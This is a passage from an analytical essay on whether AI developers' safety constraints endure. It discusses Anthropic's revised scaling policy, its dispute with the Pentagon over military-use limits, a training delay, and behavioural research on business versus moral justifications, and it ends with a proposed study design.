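The company's main reason is that one developer can't control the total risk, because if it stops and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standard alone.

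thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, which gave it room to make changes. But the original commitment wasn't conditional on rivals, and the company could have written it that way from the start.

By the measure used for the other cases, Google dropped its constraint, Anthropic weakened its own, and OpenAI created a way to weaken one later. These changes came between about 16 months and six and a half years after the companies made the promises. A safety motive therefore doesn't guarantee that a constraint will last. These cases aren't enough to establish how often such constraints fail, because news coverage, like accident histories, favours change and rarely mentions that a company has kept a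 promise for another year.

Even Anthropic's policy contains a less noticed constraint that has lasted. In May 2025 the company activated safeguards to keep its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. It still promises to maintain or improve these safeguards whatever its rivals do. That same month, however, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats in question didn't require protection against it.

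Anthropic says it could introduce these safeguards at "reasonable costs" but that this might not be true of later ones. It made only the later set depend on what others do. Within this one policy, expected cost explains this difference better than motive does, because Anthropic adopted both sets for safety.

### The limits Anthropic kept

On the day Anthropic published that rewrite, it was also under pressure to give up two other constraints, contract terms that prohibited the US military from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the appeals court later described them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.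 On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude was a national-security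 risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December, so the September ruling still stands.

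This is stronger evidence than any of the three promises, because Anthropic faced a definite loss by a set deadline and kept the limits anyway. The pause commitment had never required it to pause. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen", and it changed the policy before reaching the levels with burdensome requirements.

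In the same week, Anthropic weakened one safety constraint and kept another at a financial loss. One possible reason is that anyone can tell whether a contract bans mass surveillance, while Anthropic found its own capability thresholds hard to apply. Another is that the loss from a broken contract is limited, whereas a developer that stops training alone might fall behind for good.

The case is also a limited example of a developer holding firm. According to the court, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security customers, leaving these two prohibitions. Keeping them also doesn't stop the military from doing what they forbid. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model whose developer accepts any lawful use, the prohibitions will stay in Anthropic's terms but no longer restrict the Pentagon.

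### Is the motive ever safety alone?

A company can benefit from being seen to keep a safety constraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says other companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The same decision can attract recruits and lose revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell which consideration was larger.

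Google's pledge had a similar background. The company published it after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some of Google's leaders may have believed in the pledge, but it also helped calm a dispute with staff the company wanted to keep. If that benefit had faded by 2025, the pledge belongs partly with the constraints that lost their practical benefit.

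Anthropic's latest decision is just as hard to classify. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

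A delay announced for safety coincided with a large gain for shareholders. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have been reacting to something else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The delay also complicates the story of the weakened pause commitment. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that three weeks before the delay, Anthropic had told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and said no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic therefore did, at least briefly, something much like what it no longer promised unconditionally. But because Anthropic chooses how long such a pause lasts, nobody outside the company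 can hold it to one.

The category "adopted for safety alone" is therefore too strict for most real cases. A workable version would include any constraint that its adopters expected to put them at a net disadvantage, counting its effects on recruitment and reputation as well as performance.

### Does a business reason weaken commitment?

Psychologists and management researchers have studied whether people treat a practice differently when someone justifies it by its results instead of by principle. None of the best-known studies involves engineers deciding whether to remove a safeguard, so each covers only part of the question.

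In a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan studied how companies justify diversity. They used an algorithm to classify 410 statements from Fortune 500 companies and found that the business case (diversity improves performance) was far more common than the fairness case (diversity is right). Then, in five experiments, they randomly assigned about 2,500 participants to read different justifications from a prospective employer. Gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender professionals who read the business case expected to feel about 11% less belonging than those who read the fairness case. The researchers found similar effects among women in science and engineering and among African American students.

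The experiments measured how job seekers felt about a company, not whether the company later abandoned diversity. But if safety-minded engineers react the same way to a company that values safety for its returns, fewer of them may join, leaving fewer people to object if the company drops its safety constraints when the returns end. Nobody has tested this with AI companies, and engineers may not respond to a safety policy as people respond to a statement about their own group.

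A principled justification can also make a reversal more embarrassing. In 2017, Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt published 15 studies, with 5,552 participants in total, on leaders who change their minds. Participants considered a leader more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if the leader had defended the abandoned position on moral rather than practical grounds. Even participants who agreed with the new position considered the leader hypocritical.

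The responses to AI developers fit this pattern. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, while hardly anyone outside the field noticed when developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty. In the keep-or-drop model, expected criticism adds to A, the private loss from dropping a constraint. It evidently didn't add enough to stop Google from dropping its pledge. Expected criticism may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic now describes many of its safety goals as public targets and says they are not "hard commitments".

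The best-known evidence from real behaviour comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as something they could buy. When the centres removed the fine in week 17, lateness stayed at the higher level.

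This suggests that a financial reason can displace a moral one, and that the moral reason may not return when the financial one is removed. If the same happens in companies, arguing for a safety constraint by its payoff could leave the constraint weaker once the payoff ends than if nobody had mentioned it. However, the fine charged parents for misbehaving, whereas a payoff rewards good behaviour. The study also covered only ten day-care centres, and the parents had no equivalent of a safety team to remind them why punctuality mattered.

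Studies of corporate social responsibility, meaning companies' voluntary social and environmental work, have mixed findings. Sebastian Hafenbrädl and Daniel Waeger found in 2017 that executives who believe markets are fair tend to believe more strongly that social responsibility pays. Yet those executives were no more inclined to engage in it, partly because ethical problems outraged them less. So belief in a financial payoff may be a poor substitute for caring about the harm.

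Caroline Flammer and Ioannis Ioannou found a more encouraging result in the financial crisis that began in 2007. When credit became scarce, American companies cut jobs and spending on buildings and equipment, but largely maintained research and social responsibility. If managers saw social responsibility as an investment, a business reason protected it through a severe shock. But the expected payoff remained, so the study can't show what those companies would have done if it had disappeared.

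Engineering decisions differ from all of these in ways that could matter. Companies often record safeguards in code, tests and procedures, so a safeguard can outlast the people who cared about it. An engineer may also remove a safeguard without seeing this as a moral choice, for example by setting a penalty's weight to zero to speed up training. The research makes it plausible that the original reason for a constraint affects how long it lasts, but gives no usable estimate of how much.

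### What a fair test would need

As with Rasmussen's model, researchers would have to start before they knew the outcomes and list every constraint that meets a written definition, not just the famous ones. They would find some of these constraints in public documents. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for most new versions of its policy.

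Training choices such as a KL penalty rarely appear in such documents. Evaluators who work inside companies could record these choices confidentially and publish only totals. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access" and says Anthropic has begun working with some.

For each constraint, the researchers would then record why the company adopted it, using memos, design documents and interviews from that time. Because a company may have had both motives, two people might independently rate each constraint from 0 (safety alone) to 10 (performance alone). They shouldn't know whether the company later dropped the constraint, because knowing could bias how they read the documents.

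Finding when a constraint stopped improving performance would require repeated experiments. With each new generation of models, a developer could train versions with and without the constraint and compare the constrained version with the best alternative. The developer might conclude that the benefit has ended once the constraint brings no measurable gain for two generations in a row. Testing small models would be cheaper, but the results may not hold for the largest systems.

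The researchers would also have to measure how long each constraint lasts from the time it first becomes a net burden. A constraint adopted for safety is a burden from the day of adoption, whereas one adopted for performance becomes a burden only when its payoff ends. If the study instead started following both kinds in 2027, the older safety constraints on its list would already have survived years of pressure, which would make safety constraints look more durable than they are. The researchers should also compare similarly burdensome constraints, since otherwise they might mistake the effect of the burden's size for the effect of motive.

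Testing whether constraints adopted for safety alone last longer than those adopted because they improved performance would require many constraints of each kind. If companies drop 60% of one kind and 20% of the other, a study would need about 23 of each to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). If they drop 60% and 40%, it would need about 97 of each.

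Constraints at the same company also share managers, rivals and finances, so they don't count as fully separate evidence. A common correction is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of constraints and m is the number per company. ρ measures how alike outcomes within a company are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 200 constraints at 10 companies and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 200 / 2.9, or about 69. That would be enough to detect the larger difference but not the smaller one. There are only a few leading AI developers, so the study would probably have to include other software companies.

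A randomised experiment could better isolate the effect of the reason for adoption. Researchers could hire 200 programmers for a month and give them all the same automatic check on their code. They would tell half that it makes debugging faster and the other half that it protects users. For the first two weeks it would do both. An update would then make the check slow and stop it from speeding up debugging, and the researchers would count how many programmers in each group switched it off.
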